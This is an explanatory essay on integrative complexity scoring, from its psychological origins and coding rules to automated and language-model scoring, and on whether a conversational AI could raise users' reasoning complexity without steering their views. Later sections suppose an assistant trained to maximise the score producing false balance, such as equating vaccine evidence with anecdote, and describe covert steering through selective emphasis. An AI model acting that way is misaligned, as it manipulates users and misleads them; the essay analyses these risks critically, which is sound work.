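# Can conversational AI raise users' integrative complexity without steering their conclusions?

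## What integrative complexity is and how it is scored

Integrative complexity (IC) is a score from 1 to 7 for how far a piece of speech or writing distinguishes several perspectives on an issue and connects them. It measures how a person reasons about a question, not which answer they reach. People now discuss contested questions with AI assistants, so it would be useful to know whether an assistant can raise the complexity of its users' reasoning without also moving them toward one side. It might leave their reasoning unchanged, or it might improve their reasoning but also steer them to one conclusion through what it mentions and how it words it. Testing this therefore requires measuring users' reasoning and their conclusions separately. Psychologists have been measuring the complexity of people's reasoning for a long time.

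### From a personality test to political speeches

Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, trace the measure to George Kelly's 1955 personal construct theory, which explains personality through the distinctions people draw to make sense of the world. In 1961 Harvey, Hunt and Schroder proposed that people normally develop through four stages of increasingly complex thinking, and that some kinds of upbringing leave a person stuck at an early stage. In 1967 Schroder, Driver and Streufert replaced the stages with a continuum of "conceptual complexity". It had two components, differentiation and integration, which later versions have kept. Differentiation means recognising more than one legitimate perspective on an issue, or more than one dimension of it. Integration means connecting those perspectives or dimensions, for example through a trade-off or a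 principle that explains why they differ, so it requires differentiation first.

Researchers in those years thought of complexity mainly as a stable trait. According to Tetlock, Peterson and Berry, they relied heavily on the Paragraph Completion Test, in which participants continued openings such as "When I am criticized" or "Rules" and typically had a minute or two for each. In most studies, the majority of scores fell in the narrow range between 1 and 2. Later researchers allowed up to ten minutes per opening.

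Peter Suedfeld, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, began using the scoring outside the laboratory. In 1976 he and Rank applied it to revolutionary leaders. His review *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010) dates the first article using the measure to that year. His student Philip Tetlock extended the scoring to the United States Senate, and Tetlock (1984) describes how a coding system made for a laboratory test came to be used on politicians who would never take one. Suedfeld and Tetlock also studied international crises together. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) reports that the complexity of leaders' statements fell as the crises before the First World War and the Korean War reached their climax, but held steady or rose in three crises that ended without war, including the Cuban missile crisis.

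When researchers turned to archives, they also changed what they took the score to mean. They kept the name conceptual complexity for the trait, a person's customary level, and used integrative complexity for the state, the level someone shows on a given subject at a given time. States can vary a lot. The Confederate general Robert E. Lee averaged 4.60 around the battle of Antietam and 1.50 at Spotsylvania, when the war was going against him, and his score rose sharply again once he had decided to surrender. One conversation with an AI assistant could plausibly shift a user's state, but a higher score straight after it is weak evidence of lasting change.

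### What each score requires

*The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (Baker-Brown et al., 1992) sets out the rules for the scale. A coder gives a 1 when the writer judges everything on a single dimension and allows nothing to count on the other side. A coder gives a 3 when the writer recognizes at least two distinct dimensions or perspectives but doesn't say how they relate. The University of British Columbia's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines*, an answer key that Suedfeld's laboratory wrote for trainees, notes that even a large number of perspectives or dimensions alone never justifies a score above 3.

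To score a 5, the writer must state a connection, such as a trade-off between two goals, an interaction between causes, an attribute shared by two apparently different things, or a reason why sensible people see the same event differently. To score a 7, the writer must also give a general principle that explains how those connections work and often where they stop holding.

The even scores are transitional. A coder uses them when the writer implies what the next odd score would require without spelling it out. In a passage scored 4, the writer hints at a connection, and in one scored 6, the writer includes an overarching scheme but does not fully develop it. Often, a passage scores 2 only because the writer qualifies a claim. One practice passage is a flat statement of opinion that would have scored 1, but the words "among other things" raise it to 2 because they show that the author knows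 of other methods.

Certain phrases suggest a particular score to coders, such as "absolutely" and "everyone agrees" for a 1, or "on the other hand" and "nevertheless" for a 3. Baker-Brown and colleagues call these phrases content flags and warn that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for any score, so coders still have to read the passage.

### One conclusion, four scores

Suppose a city is debating a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours, and four residents write in to support it. The letters are invented, and the scores apply the manual's rules. The first resident writes:

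> The city should bring in the congestion charge. The traffic is a disgrace and everyone agrees that it has to stop. The people complaining are drivers who want the road to themselves.

This is a 1. Traffic is the only consideration, and the writer mentions the opponents only to dismiss them.

> The charge would clear the streets and make the buses run on time. On the other hand, it would take a substantial part of a night cleaner's pay, and she has every right to be angry about that. I still say the city should bring it in.

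This is a 3. The writer treats the cleaner's complaint as legitimate, and it concerns fairness, a different dimension from the smooth running of the buses. But the writer takes a side without saying how the two considerations are related.

> The charge clears the streets only if it is high enough to make people leave their cars at home, and a fee that high is hardest on the night cleaner who has no bus to take. The more the charge reduces traffic, the more she has to pay. I think the delays to full buses every morning matter more, so the city should introduce the charge.

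The passage now scores a 5 because it makes a trade-off explicit. The writer recognizes that the same feature of the charge produces both the benefit and the harm, and weighs the two against each other.

> A city always rations its road space, either through queues, which take everyone's time, or through a charge, which takes money. Either way, the heaviest burden falls on people who have no other way to travel. So smooth traffic conflicts with fairness in a district without night buses but is compatible with it in one that has them, and the conflict shrinks as the fees pay for new routes. Our centre has its buses, and the revenue will pay for buses in the outskirts, so the city should introduce the charge.

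Here, the trade-off from the third letter is a special case of a principle about rationing. The principle explains when the trade-off is strong and when it weakens, as a score of 7 requires.

All four residents would tick the same box in a referendum, and four opponents of the charge could write letters with the same four scores. The specimens in the literature are just as indifferent to politics. For a 7, Suedfeld and colleagues print a passage about a party's work and the economic laws of socialism; for a 5, an appeal to act on global warming. They insist that complexity has no bearing on whether a position is moral or correct, and their examples are pointed ones. The abolitionists of the 1850s reasoned simply, and so did Churchill about Nazi Germany, while Chamberlain showed comparatively high complexity at Munich and was outmanoeuvred by Hitler. A rise in the score is therefore no proof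 that a user has reached a better answer. (Whether complex reasoning tends in practice to pull people toward moderate positions is a separate and empirical matter.)

### How coders work, and how far they agree

Trainees have traditionally learned the scoring in a workshop lasting from several days to two weeks. People working alone can instead follow the University of British Columbia's *Integrative Complexity Training READ ME!* (2005), which has them read the manual, score practice passages that the laboratory chose because they are awkward to score, and then take a test without help. In either case, a coder qualifies by reaching a correlation of .85 with an expert's scores. The 1992 chapter also allows 85% agreement.

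A correlation of 1 means that two coders' scores rise and fall together perfectly, but it doesn't rule out a constant gap between them. A coder who always scored one point higher than the expert would still correlate perfectly with the expert. Within an experiment this does little harm, because the same error affects both groups and cancels out when they are compared. Comparing averages from different teams' studies is riskier.

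The procedure for archival studies is also a good template for experiments. A researcher randomly selects at least five passages for each person and occasion, leaving out unscorable material such as quotations, proverbs and irony. Each passage is usually a paragraph about one idea. The researcher removes anything that could identify the source or the period, then separate coders score the passages blind. The mean score is the data point. In a study of an AI assistant, blind coders would not know who talked to the assistant or whether a text was written before or after the conversation.

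Blinded coders can still see the opinion in the text. Suedfeld and colleagues concede in their 1992 chapter that a coder's reaction to the thoughts in a passage may affect the score. The answer key advises trainees who see a qualification in one emphatic paragraph to check that their own thoughts on the topic are not interfering. Coders may well have views on a dispute like the congestion charge, so a study should at least check whether those who support the charge and those who oppose it give the same letters similar scores.

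Experts also disagree among themselves. The key lists one passage as "4 or 5", with the comment that scoring depends largely on the scorer's interpretation. It listed another as a 3 for years, until a workshop in May 2000 decided that the last sentence hinted at an overarching scheme and the passage deserved a 4. These differences are only one point, but the step from 3 to 4 marks the beginning of integration.

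From one occasion to the next, a person's scores on the completion test correlate in the .80s to .90s when the openings come from the same domain and in the .40s to .70s when they come from different ones, according to the 1992 chapter. Someone who reasons in a complex way about tax may reason more simply about immigration. If an experimenter asks about one topic before the conversation and another afterwards, the difference in scores will include a good deal of this variation between topics. Improvement on one topic also doesn't guarantee improvement on another.

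The mean score also needs careful reading, because ordinary scores are low. Expert coders gave American presidents' State of the Union addresses a mean of 1.78. Suppose a user writes five passages that each score 1, then adds a small hedge to each after a session with an assistant, raising them all to 2. The mean rises by 1 point, although the user has not yet stated a second perspective. Another user also starts with five 1s but changes only one passage, working out a real trade-off that raises it to 5. That user's mean rises by only 0.8. Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019) argue in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* that the seven scores are ordered categories and that the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. A study is more informative if it reports the share of texts reaching 3 and 5 alongside the mean.

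Scores also depend on the circumstances. People score higher when they have had time to think and plan, lower under time pressure, and usually higher in writing than in transcribed speech. If one group discusses a topic with a chatbot for ten minutes and another writes about it without preparation, the first group may score higher just because it spent ten minutes on the topic. The comparison group should therefore spend the same amount of time on the same topic.

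A coder may also be unsure whose complexity a text reflects. Historians have this problem with political speeches, which ghostwriters may have written. Suedfeld and his co-authors are not very concerned about it. They argue that leaders edit important speeches or choose writers who think as they do, and that Canadian prime ministers scored no differently in prepared and spontaneous speeches. We shouldn't assume the same reasoning applies to a text in which a user may have pasted an assistant's sentences.

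### Two ways to be complex

The overall score has another problem as a target. Differentiation covers dimensions as well as perspectives, so a writer can score for it without conceding anything to the other side. In *Two ways to be complex and why they matter* (2008), Conway, Thoemmes and colleagues divided the score on this basis into dialectical and elaborative complexity. Dialectical complexity comes from a tension between competing perspectives, each of which the writer takes seriously. Elaborative complexity comes from developing one perspective in a complex way.

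A fifth letter about the congestion charge shows how far the elaborative kind can go:

> The city should bring in the charge. It would take cars off the road, so the buses would run faster. Faster buses would persuade more drivers to leave their cars at home, which would make the air cleaner for the schools along the route.

The writer of this letter describes several distinct benefits and explains how they reinforce one another. In the answer key, a practice passage scores 5 for a clear expression of "mutual influence and interdependence", and this letter could reasonably get the same score. Yet its writer has thought no more about the night cleaner than the writer of the first letter did.

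Under the University of British Columbia key, a list of reasons for a single opinion earns no credit as differentiation. In one practice passage, a holidaymaker gives several reasons for finding an island pleasant, and the passage scores a 2 because of some qualifying phrases. Reasons count when they identify distinct attributes that together guide a judgement. Another passage, explaining why "we could not vote against" a resolution, earns a 4 for describing it as moderate, objectively worded and fair to the background of the dispute, although all three attributes support the same vote. The global-warming appeal used as an example of a 5 is also advocacy. Its author promises that "we can win on both counts", jobs and a cleaner environment, and doesn't present any opposing views.

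An assistant could raise users' scores this way without anyone intending it to. If a user mentions supporting the charge, and the assistant supplies three further grounds for it and explains how they fit together, the user's next paragraph may well score higher. But the user has only gained a better case for a view they already held, and may now be less open to opposing arguments. Since the hope is that people will come to understand perspectives other than their own, a rise in elaborative complexity alone does not count as success, and on a contested issue it may be a warning sign. A convincing result needs a rise in dialectical complexity. Few studies of AI assistants report the two types separately, so readers often have to ask what kind of reasons the users added.

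### AutoIC

Hand scoring is slow, so researchers have wanted to automate it since long before chatbots. The best-known program is AutoIC, which Conway, Conway and colleagues introduced in *Automated Integrative Complexity* (2014). The developers' page, the University of Montana's *Automated Integrative Complexity*, offers separate dialectical and elaborative scores as well as the overall one.

AutoIC uses a dictionary of more than 3,500 words and phrases. Experienced coders compiled most of it by hand from language they associated with complex or simple reasoning, then added synonyms. The program divides a document into paragraphs of equal size and starts each at 1. It then adds points for phrases according to how reliably they signal complexity, using 13 categories. For example, "on the other hand" adds 2 points because it rarely appears without differentiation. However many differentiation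 phrases a paragraph contains, it can't score above 3 unless it also contains an entry from the integration lists, such as "proportional to" or "integrated with". This cap follows the human scoring rule that integration requires differentiation. The document's final score is a decimal number, the average of its paragraph scores.

On the standard coding test, AutoIC reached an alpha of .72. Alpha measures consistency and is not quite the same as a correlation, but .72 is well below the .85 that a human coder needs to qualify. *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* (Conway, Conway and Houck, 2020) collected the later evidence. For individual paragraphs, AutoIC's scores correlated with human coders' scores at .46 on average in the original work, .41 when counting only texts not used to build the system, and .46 to .53 in later studies. For whole documents the figures were .82 and .70,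 because errors in individual paragraphs partly cancel out.

Participants in chatbot experiments often write only a paragraph or two, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. A correlation of .46 means that AutoIC accounts for about a fifth of the variation in human scores. If its errors are random, the measured difference between two groups shrinks roughly in proportion to the correlation. A gain of 0.50 standard deviations (d = 0.50) in human scores would be only about 0.23 in AutoIC scores, which a small study could easily miss.

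The developers' own replications show the same unevenness. In counselling sessions for smokers, human coders had found lower complexity among people who went on to quit than among those who tried and failed (d = 0.74). Seeing both sides may not help someone who needs single-minded resolve. AutoIC gave d = 0.77 on the same paragraphs and 0.39 on the full transcripts. It also found the decline in complexity in State of the Union addresses over a president's first term, but with d = 0.06, compared with 0.33 from hand scoring. It did not reproduce a reported link between the pattern of decline and re-election. Conway and colleagues point out that the original finding could be wrong, because it rested on a small sample of each speech.

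Robertson and colleagues criticise AutoIC more harshly, objecting that a system built on vocabulary measures what people say, while IC is about how they say it. They trained a rival classifier on both vocabulary and parts of speech, then compared the two systems on the official test of 30 passages using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false assignments to a category. AutoIC scored .40 and their system scored between .46 and .49. Neither program correctly classified any of the five passages with an official score of 5 or more.

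Robertson and colleagues put AutoIC at some disadvantage in the comparison by rounding its scores down, so that a 2.9 counted as a 2. Conway and colleagues responded with a test on longer texts. They paired each of 51 extracts from classic works of philosophy with Donald Trump's part in each of three presidential debates, making 153 pairings. AutoIC scored the philosopher higher in every pairing. The rival system did so in only 51, largely because it gave every philosopher exactly 3. This is a good argument for scoring with decimals, but the test was otherwise lenient, since telling Kant from a campaign debate is much easier than telling a user's second draft from the first.

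AutoIC is a reasonable instrument for finding broad differences across thousands of texts, but a poor one for deciding whether an individual user has learned to integrate, because the evidence for it is weakest in the part of the scale that measures integration. Its scores are also easy to inflate, since a user who picks up "on the other hand" from an assistant's prose gains 2 points whether or not their thinking has changed. AutoIC is still better than some alternatives. Researchers have sometimes used the "analytic thinking" score from the word-counting program LIWC as a direct measure of integrative complexity, though it correlates with expert coding at just .14.

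### Do longer texts score higher?

The four letters in favour of the congestion charge are 32, 48, 69 and 108 words long. Stating a principle about rationing takes more words than calling the traffic a disgrace, so some link between length and score is expected. But length alone might raise scores, which would be a particular problem if people write more after chatting with a talkative assistant.

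In their 1992 chapter, Suedfeld and colleagues write that no data show that paragraph length significantly influences scores for archival material. A page later, they report a study in which scores correlated significantly with total word count, sentence length and the use of long words, though these explained only a small part of the variation. Both can be true if length matters a little and archival paragraphs are mostly of similar size. AutoIC's developers found in 2014 that its agreement with human coders held after controlling for superficial markers of complexity.

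The most useful evidence on length comes from Robertson and colleagues, who found that length alone was among the worst predictors of the human scores they trained on. They then applied their classifier, which was designed not to count words, to more than 400,000 Reddit posts and comments. Longer texts generally scored higher, but scores still varied widely among texts of similar length. Length can therefore distort a comparison, but it is a very poor substitute for the score.

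Untrained readers seem more susceptible to the influence of length. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied the explanations people gave for their predictions in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Human ratings of an explanation's quality correlated at .62 with the square root of its word count, even though length was essentially unrelated to the individual forecast's accuracy. Those raters had no IC training and were judging general quality, but an experimenter who asks ordinary readers which essays seem more thoughtful should still expect them to favour the long ones.

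Adjusting statistically for length can overcorrect. If an assistant gets people to set out a trade-off they would otherwise have skipped, the extra sentences are part of the improvement, and the adjustment removes some of that improvement. Researchers do better to report the result with and without the adjustment, or to give everyone the same word limit.

### Scoring by language models

Large language models can take a whole passage into account, so they should score IC better than a dictionary can. Karvetski, Tetlock and colleagues have come close to testing this. They wrote plain-language descriptions of sixty reasoning patterns, including dialectical and elaborative reasoning, and had a model, GPT-4o for most of the results, rate each pattern on a three-point scale in more than 55,000 explanations from the tournament. A composite of the ratings correlated at .19 with the accuracy of single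 forecasts and at .51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season, compared with .06 and .39 for older text-analysis methods. The ratings changed little when the researchers switched models or reworded the prompts.

So a language model can extract meaningful information about reasoning from short, untidy texts, and do it better than word-counting. However, none of these ratings is a score on the 1 to 7 scale, and they were tested against forecasting accuracy, a measure that has no equivalent in most political argument. The only standard for whether a letter about a congestion charge deserves a 5 is the judgement of trained coders, so a language model's scores have to be tested against theirs.

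Many studies have compared language models with human raters at marking essays, but we can't borrow their figures either. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) brings many of these studies together but gives no pooled estimate. Some studies reported correlations, others reported a weighted agreement statistic, and some published only their best result.

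A team that wants to use a language model to score IC in an experiment should therefore have qualified coders blindly score a random sample of the same texts and publish how closely the model agrees with them. It should report agreement separately for passages scored 4 or higher, where the older programs failed. The official test is a doubtful substitute because a model that does well on it may have been trained on the material. Suedfeld's laboratory was already distributing its practice passages, answers and test over the internet in 2005.

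## Whether complexity can rise while the conclusion stays put

The four letters about the congestion charge all make the same recommendation, although their scores run from 1 to 7. They suggest a simple argument that an assistant could improve people's reasoning without moving their opinions:

1. Coders score the structure of a text and ignore its conclusion.
2. So people can hold any conclusion at any level of complexity.
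3. So an assistant could raise a user's complexity and leave the conclusion alone.

Coders of integrative complexity ignore which side a writer takes, with one important qualification. But that doesn't mean people who start to reason in a more complex way will keep their opinions.

### Do coders ignore content?

The people who developed the scoring meant it to be neutral. Tetlock (1984), in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, points out that Karl Marx and Adam Smith argued for opposite economic systems, both in highly complex ways. Sharp, Shariff and LaBouff (2020), in *Religious complexity and intergroup bias*, cite a more extreme example from the scoring manual, which is that someone could make a complex argument in favour of the Nazi party.

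A writer's integrative complexity score depends partly on whether they think the other side has a point, though not on which side they take. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2021), in *Group-level integrative complexity*, quote the manual's criterion for a score of 3, which requires the writer to recognise other perspectives or dimensions and accept them as "relevant, legitimate, justifiable or valid". Whether an opposing view has any legitimacy is itself a matter of opinion, and sometimes it is what people are arguing about.

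Suedfeld and colleagues wrote in 1992 that researchers needed to test whether structure and content are independent in practice by scoring the same texts for both. Untrained readers are probably less neutral than coders. The University of Montana lists a 2016 paper by Conway, Houck and colleagues with the subtitle "Believing those who agree with you are more complex than they are". It would be unwise to treat users' opinions of whether an assistant's answers were thoughtful as a measure of complexity.

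### The case against separability

The main objection starts from the legitimacy requirement. Brodbeck and colleagues illustrate the scale with the question of whether the state should force people to work in return for welfare benefits. At level 1, a person strictly rejects the idea. At level 3, the person still finds compulsion problematic but acknowledges that people usually earn their living by working. At level 5, the person thinks that whether compulsion is appropriate may depend on each recipient's situation. The example is only meant to explain the levels, but the person's conclusion changes as the score rises, from opposing all compulsion to being prepared to consider it in some cases.

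An objector would say there is a reason for this. An absolute position combines a verdict with a denial that anything counts against it. To score a 3 by taking the other side seriously, a person has to give up the denial. The verdict then depends on weighing considerations, and it can change with the circumstances. The person may give the same answer as before but no longer holds quite the same view. The change is also always from absolute to conditional, so an assistant that raises complexity asks more of a pacifist than of someone who already judges wars by their harms and benefits.

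Some people think it is wrong even to consider certain trade-offs. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock discuss questions such as how much money one's children or loyalty to one's country are worth. People find such questions offensive as well as difficult. An assistant that asks these users to weigh such values against each other has already taken the position that they can be weighed.

There are practical reasons to hold a value absolutely. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* observes that people who don't drink never have to ask themselves whether they have had enough. It also argues that absolute values leave people unable to compromise or deliberate. The view that users would be better off holding fewer absolute values is a substantive one about how people should live, and many religious and moral traditions reject it.

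A user could avoid the objection by distinguishing dimensions of the issue instead of perspectives on it. The strict opponent of compulsory work could explain how the policy's injustice and its administrative cost make each other worse. This answer might score a 5 without conceding anything to the other side. Unfortunately, this is elaborative complexity, so the improvement least likely to change the user's conclusion is also the least worth having.

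### Holding a firm view with both sides in mind

The best reply is that granting a consideration some weight is different from granting it enough weight to win. The welfare example can be rewritten so that the verdict stays where it was:

> Most people work for a living, so it is fair to ask why people on benefits should not. But most of those who can work find a job without being forced, and the penalties fall on those who can't. The more strictly the state enforces a work requirement, the less fair it becomes, so the state should not force anyone to work.

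This invented writer takes the argument from fairness seriously, explains how enforcement and fairness interact, and still opposes all compulsion. The passage could earn a 5 under the manual's rules. But the writer has given something up, because the opposition now depends on a claim about who finds work, and evidence could overturn that claim. I expect many people would welcome this trade-off.

So the objection holds for how absolute a person's view is, but not for which side they take. Someone who already admits that the other side has a point can work out how the two sides are related without giving up any of their own view. But someone who thinks the other side has no point at all can't become more complex in the dialectical sense without changing that belief.

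People can combine complexity with firm and opposing views. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers split into hawks, who favoured military action, and doves. Guttieri, Suedfeld and Wallace scored this inner circle's documents and, according to Suedfeld and colleagues, found no difference in complexity between the two camps, in public or in private. Andrei Gromyko, the long-serving Soviet foreign minister, maintained relatively high complexity during crises in which his colleagues' scores fell. This evidently did not make him accommodating, since Western diplomats nicknamed him "Mr Nyet".

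### Value pluralism

A few examples are enough to show that firm views and complex reasoning are compatible, but not how often the two go together or why some people reason in more complex ways than others. Tetlock developed his value pluralism model to explain those differences.

In the model, people who hold two values that call for opposite policies find the conflict uncomfortable and prefer to resolve it with the least effort. If one value matters much more to them, they can, with little thought, deny that the weaker one is important or emphasize the stronger one. If the two matter about equally, neither approach is convincing, so they have to work out how a policy would affect each value (differentiation) and find a rule for reconciling them (integration). Under this model, people therefore reason in the most complex way when two of their important values conflict and neither clearly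 dominates.

To apply this to politics, Tetlock borrowed a scheme from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. In it, democratic socialists value both freedom and equality highly, supporters of laissez-faire capitalism put freedom well above equality, communists do the reverse, and fascists value neither. Since economic policy often forces a choice between the two, complexity should peak on the moderate left and decline on either side. One older hypothesis held instead that rigid thinking is characteristic of the right. Another held that ideologues of every kind think rigidly, which gives no reason for the peak to lie left of centre.

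Tetlock tested these ideas on interviews that the political scientist Robert Putnam and two assistants conducted with members of the British House of Commons in 1967. The interviews were confidential, so the politicians had less reason to perform for an audience. Three coders, who did not know the hypotheses or the speakers' identities, scored ten paragraphs from each of 89 members.

| Group | Preferred role of the state in the economy | Members | Mean IC |
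|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme socialists | Control of all major industries | 12 | 2.17 |
| Moderate socialists | Somewhat more control, or no change | 41 | 3.07 |
| Moderate conservatives | Somewhat less control, or no change | 24 | 2.65 |
| Extreme conservatives | As little control as possible | 12 | 1.97 |

As the model predicts, the two extreme groups did not differ significantly from each other, but every other pair did. Complexity also correlated at .52 with a separate rating of each member's tolerance of opposing opinions, and the differences between the groups remained after Tetlock controlled for this rating.

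The study has two weaknesses. Tetlock inferred the members' values from their politics instead of measuring them. Also, Labour was in government in 1967, and politicians in power tend to speak in more complex ways than their opponents, who are freer to simplify. Tetlock could not rule out that being in power explained the results, but this explanation doesn't fit all the figures. The moderate conservatives were in opposition and still scored higher than the extreme socialists, whose party was in office.

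In a later laboratory study from 1986, described by Suedfeld and colleagues, Tetlock did ask participants to rank their values. Moderate liberals, who ranked both equality and their own prosperity highly, reasoned most complexly about whether they would pay more tax to help the poor. Moderate conservatives, who ranked national defence and their own prosperity highly, reasoned most complexly about whether they would pay more tax for defence. So the left has no general advantage, and each group reasons most complexly where its own values conflict. In another experiment, students wrote more complex essays about two values they saw as highly conflicting, such as the environment and a growing economy, than about two that conflicted little.

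These results give mixed support to the separability argument. They confirm that complexity isn't tied to one side of politics, but among the British politicians, knowing someone's conclusion would have made their complexity score much easier to guess. It may be possible to hold any conclusion at any level of complexity, but in practice average complexity differs between people who hold different conclusions.

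The model also implies that an assistant could raise complexity in two ways. It could point out a conflict between values the user already holds. Someone who supports the congestion charge and also cares about low-paid workers may not have thought about the night cleaner. Or the assistant could persuade the user to care more about a value they had ranked low. That changes what the user wants and is likely to change their conclusion. Either could raise the score by the same amount, so an experiment should ask participants to rank the relevant values before and after the conversation.

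Even the gentler method might change conclusions in the long run. Tetlock suspected that values and thinking style influence each other. Holding several important values makes people think in complex ways, and people who dislike ambiguity may be drawn to ideologies with a single dominant value. If so, a person who became comfortable with trade-offs might gradually move toward a more pluralistic ideology. Tetlock noted that only studies following people over time could show whether this happens.

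The third premise doesn't follow from the second. People of any weight can be good swimmers, but learning to swim may still change your weight. We can learn what happens to a person's opinions during training from experiments, but not from coding rules. Courses designed to raise IC have produced some evidence about stances.

### The American slavery debate

*The slavery debate in antebellum America* (Tetlock, Armor and Peterson, 1994) is useful for considering whether it would be bad if raising complexity pulled people away from absolute positions, because few people today doubt which side was right.

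Suedfeld and colleagues summarise a comparison of the complexity of political positions before the Civil War. Moderates who opposed slavery but also wanted to preserve the Union scored higher than either radical abolitionists or supporters of slavery. The value pluralism model predicts this because the moderates had two important values in conflict, while the abolitionists wanted slavery to end even if that meant a civil war or the breakup of the country.

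Abolitionists had moral clarity, but they scored at the lower end for integrative complexity, as did the defenders of slavery, whose position was morally opposed to theirs. Moderates scored higher, and they correctly predicted that the abolitionists' demands could lead to massive bloodshed. By present standards, however, they gave too little weight to the freedom of enslaved people compared with the survival of the Union. Coders can score whether a writer connects two considerations, but they can't use the scale to mark a writer down for weighing them badly.

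The case for immediate abolition could be complex. An abolitionist could have granted the value of the Union but argued that a Union which protected slavery was only postponing the war and making it worse. The abolitionists' lower scores may also partly reflect their role. People who attack an established policy generally express themselves more simply than those who defend one, perhaps because a campaign needs a clear message. We can't tell from public rhetoric how the abolitionists would have reasoned in private.

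Still, an assistant trying to raise users' integrative complexity in 1855 would have had reason to ask abolitionists to consider the arguments for preserving the Union. Some would have developed a stronger case for abolition, and others might have settled for compromise. The rise in complexity scores would have looked the same in both groups.

### When more complexity is worth having

The value of a higher score therefore depends on what else changes with it. Forecasting is a good test because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Karvetski and colleagues predicted forecasting accuracy with a composite of sixty patterns, only two of which were dialectical and elaborative reasoning. Others included using statistics from comparable past cases and paying attention to exactly how a question would be resolved. The composite's success is not evidence that IC by itself makes forecasts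 more accurate.

The composite was also better at identifying forecasters who were likely to do badly than at identifying the very best. One of its patterns, which the researchers expected to go with worse forecasts, is reducing a complicated situation to a simplistic view. I suspect an assistant would do more good by helping people avoid oversimplification than by coaching them from a 5 to a 7. For decisions in general, Suedfeld and colleagues cite a study that used a computer-based decision support system and found no link between the complexity of decisions and their quality.

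In international conflict, low complexity is a warning sign, but it may not be a cause. Before surprise attacks, the complexity of the attacker's statements falls, while the victim's does not. A government that has already decided to attack no longer needs to weigh alternatives, so the decision may explain the fall. Leaders may also simplify their statements to signal that they won't back down. In either case, making their speeches more complex would not have prevented the war.

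The evidence on ordinary hostility between groups has a similar limitation. In one of two online studies by Sharp and colleagues, about 300 Americans wrote about a controversy involving Muslims, such as whether a public pool should reserve swimming times for Muslim girls. Across the two studies, people who reasoned about religion in more complex ways had warmer attitudes toward religious outgroups, felt less anxious about them and favoured their own group less. These are correlations, so warmth might produce complexity rather than the reverse. If complexity does make people warmer, that would be a real benefit, but it could also change what they think the pool should do, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

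Complexity also takes time. A briefing from NSI (2023), an American research company, associates high complexity with searching for information and indecisiveness, and low complexity with decisiveness. Complex strategies use up effort that other problems may need, and they can draw attention from crucial to trivial information. Suedfeld's cognitive manager model holds that people adjust their complexity to how important and urgent a problem is and to what else they have to deal with. Someone whose house is flooding should leave without the long deliberation they could give to a vote on a congestion charge next month.

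### False balance

Complexity does the most harm when the evidence strongly favours one position. Treating the two positions as comparable is then false balance, but it can raise the score. Suppose a parent writes, "Vaccines do not cause autism. The large studies have settled that." This is true and scores a 1. After a conversation with an assistant, the parent writes, "Scientists have found no link, but parents who saw their children change have equally valid evidence." This would probably score a 3, even though the parent's understanding has got worse. An assistant trained to maximise integrative complexity would learn to produce many more such conversations.

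Neville Chamberlain's foreign policy in the 1930s is another example. He tried to balance deterrence with reassurances that Britain understood Germany's legitimate security concerns. His policy was complex partly because he assumed a reasonable settlement could satisfy Hitler's aims.

An assistant can avoid much of this by encouraging complexity about the parts of an issue that are still open. It can state plainly that vaccines do not cause autism and then help the parent think about whether schools should require vaccination, which means weighing the protection of other children against parents' authority over their own. It can also explain why sensible people came to believe in a link. Parents often first notice signs of autism at about the age when children receive several vaccines. Understanding how people made that mistake broadens the parent's perspective without suggesting that the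 link is real.

This requires someone to decide which questions are settled. The decision is easy for vaccines and autism but much harder for the effect of immigration on wages, where a partisan could declare the question settled too early or treat it as open for too long. A developer can't use the IC score to make this judgement, because the score doesn't include the information needed to make it.

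### Four things that complexity is not

Accuracy is the easiest to distinguish from complexity. Suppose a forecaster writes that 19 of the last 20 governments in this position survived a confidence vote, so this one probably will too. The passage would score about 1 for complexity because it gives one consideration and no opposing view, but it may be the best forecast anyone could make. If an assistant persuaded her to also weigh the prime minister's bad press and the mood in parliament, her score would rise and her forecast might well get worse.

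Ambivalence, which means having positive and negative feelings about the same thing, is hard to distinguish from complexity in the middle of the scale. "Part of me thinks the charge is right, and part of me thinks it is cruel" could score a 3 because the writer accepts both reactions as legitimate, but the writer is also torn. The difference shows if the writer goes on to work out when the charge would be cruel and when it would not. That moves the writer toward a 5, and the writer may stop feeling torn. A study that used mixed feelings as a measure of complexity would then record a drop in complexity when it had actually risen.

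Intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be limited or wrong, is different from complexity. Someone who writes, "I know very little about this and I may be wrong, but a charge is just another tax", shows humility but almost no complexity. A person may also be complex without being humble, explaining well how every perspective fits together while feeling certain that nobody else has done so. Suedfeld and colleagues report moderate correlations between complexity as a trait and narcissism, although they suspect that some of the unflattering ratings reflect how complex people reacted to a gruelling weekend of assessment.

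Moderation is the most difficult to separate from complexity, because the two often occur together in practice, as they did among the British politicians. A person can reach the middle of a scale without complex reasoning, by splitting the difference or not caring. The hard case is a person who gets there by reasoning well. Suppose an assistant talked to equal numbers of abolitionists and defenders of slavery, and both groups came to see more of the other's concerns and moved toward the middle. Their complexity scores would rise, the average stance would not change, and neither side could complain of favouritism. But every abolitionist who moved would have moved away from the right answer.

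## What counts as steering, and how to measure it apart from complexity

Steering means moving users toward one side of an issue through an assistant's choice of content, order, framing or tone, whether or not anyone intends it. It is covert when nobody tells users about it. People also change their minds when they learn something or think a question through, so a change of mind is not in itself evidence of steering.

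### Four ways a conclusion can change

Suppose a resident opposes the congestion charge, discusses it with an assistant, and ends up supporting it. The assistant may have given her a reason she could inspect. For example, if it told her the city would spend the revenue on night buses and showed her the budget, she could check the figures and decide for herself whether the buses justified the charge.

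Or the assistant may have presented the facts selectively, describing faster buses and cleaner air for three paragraphs and mentioning the night cleaner's pay in half a sentence. Even if everything in that answer were true, an equally accurate answer with the emphasis reversed might have left her opposed.

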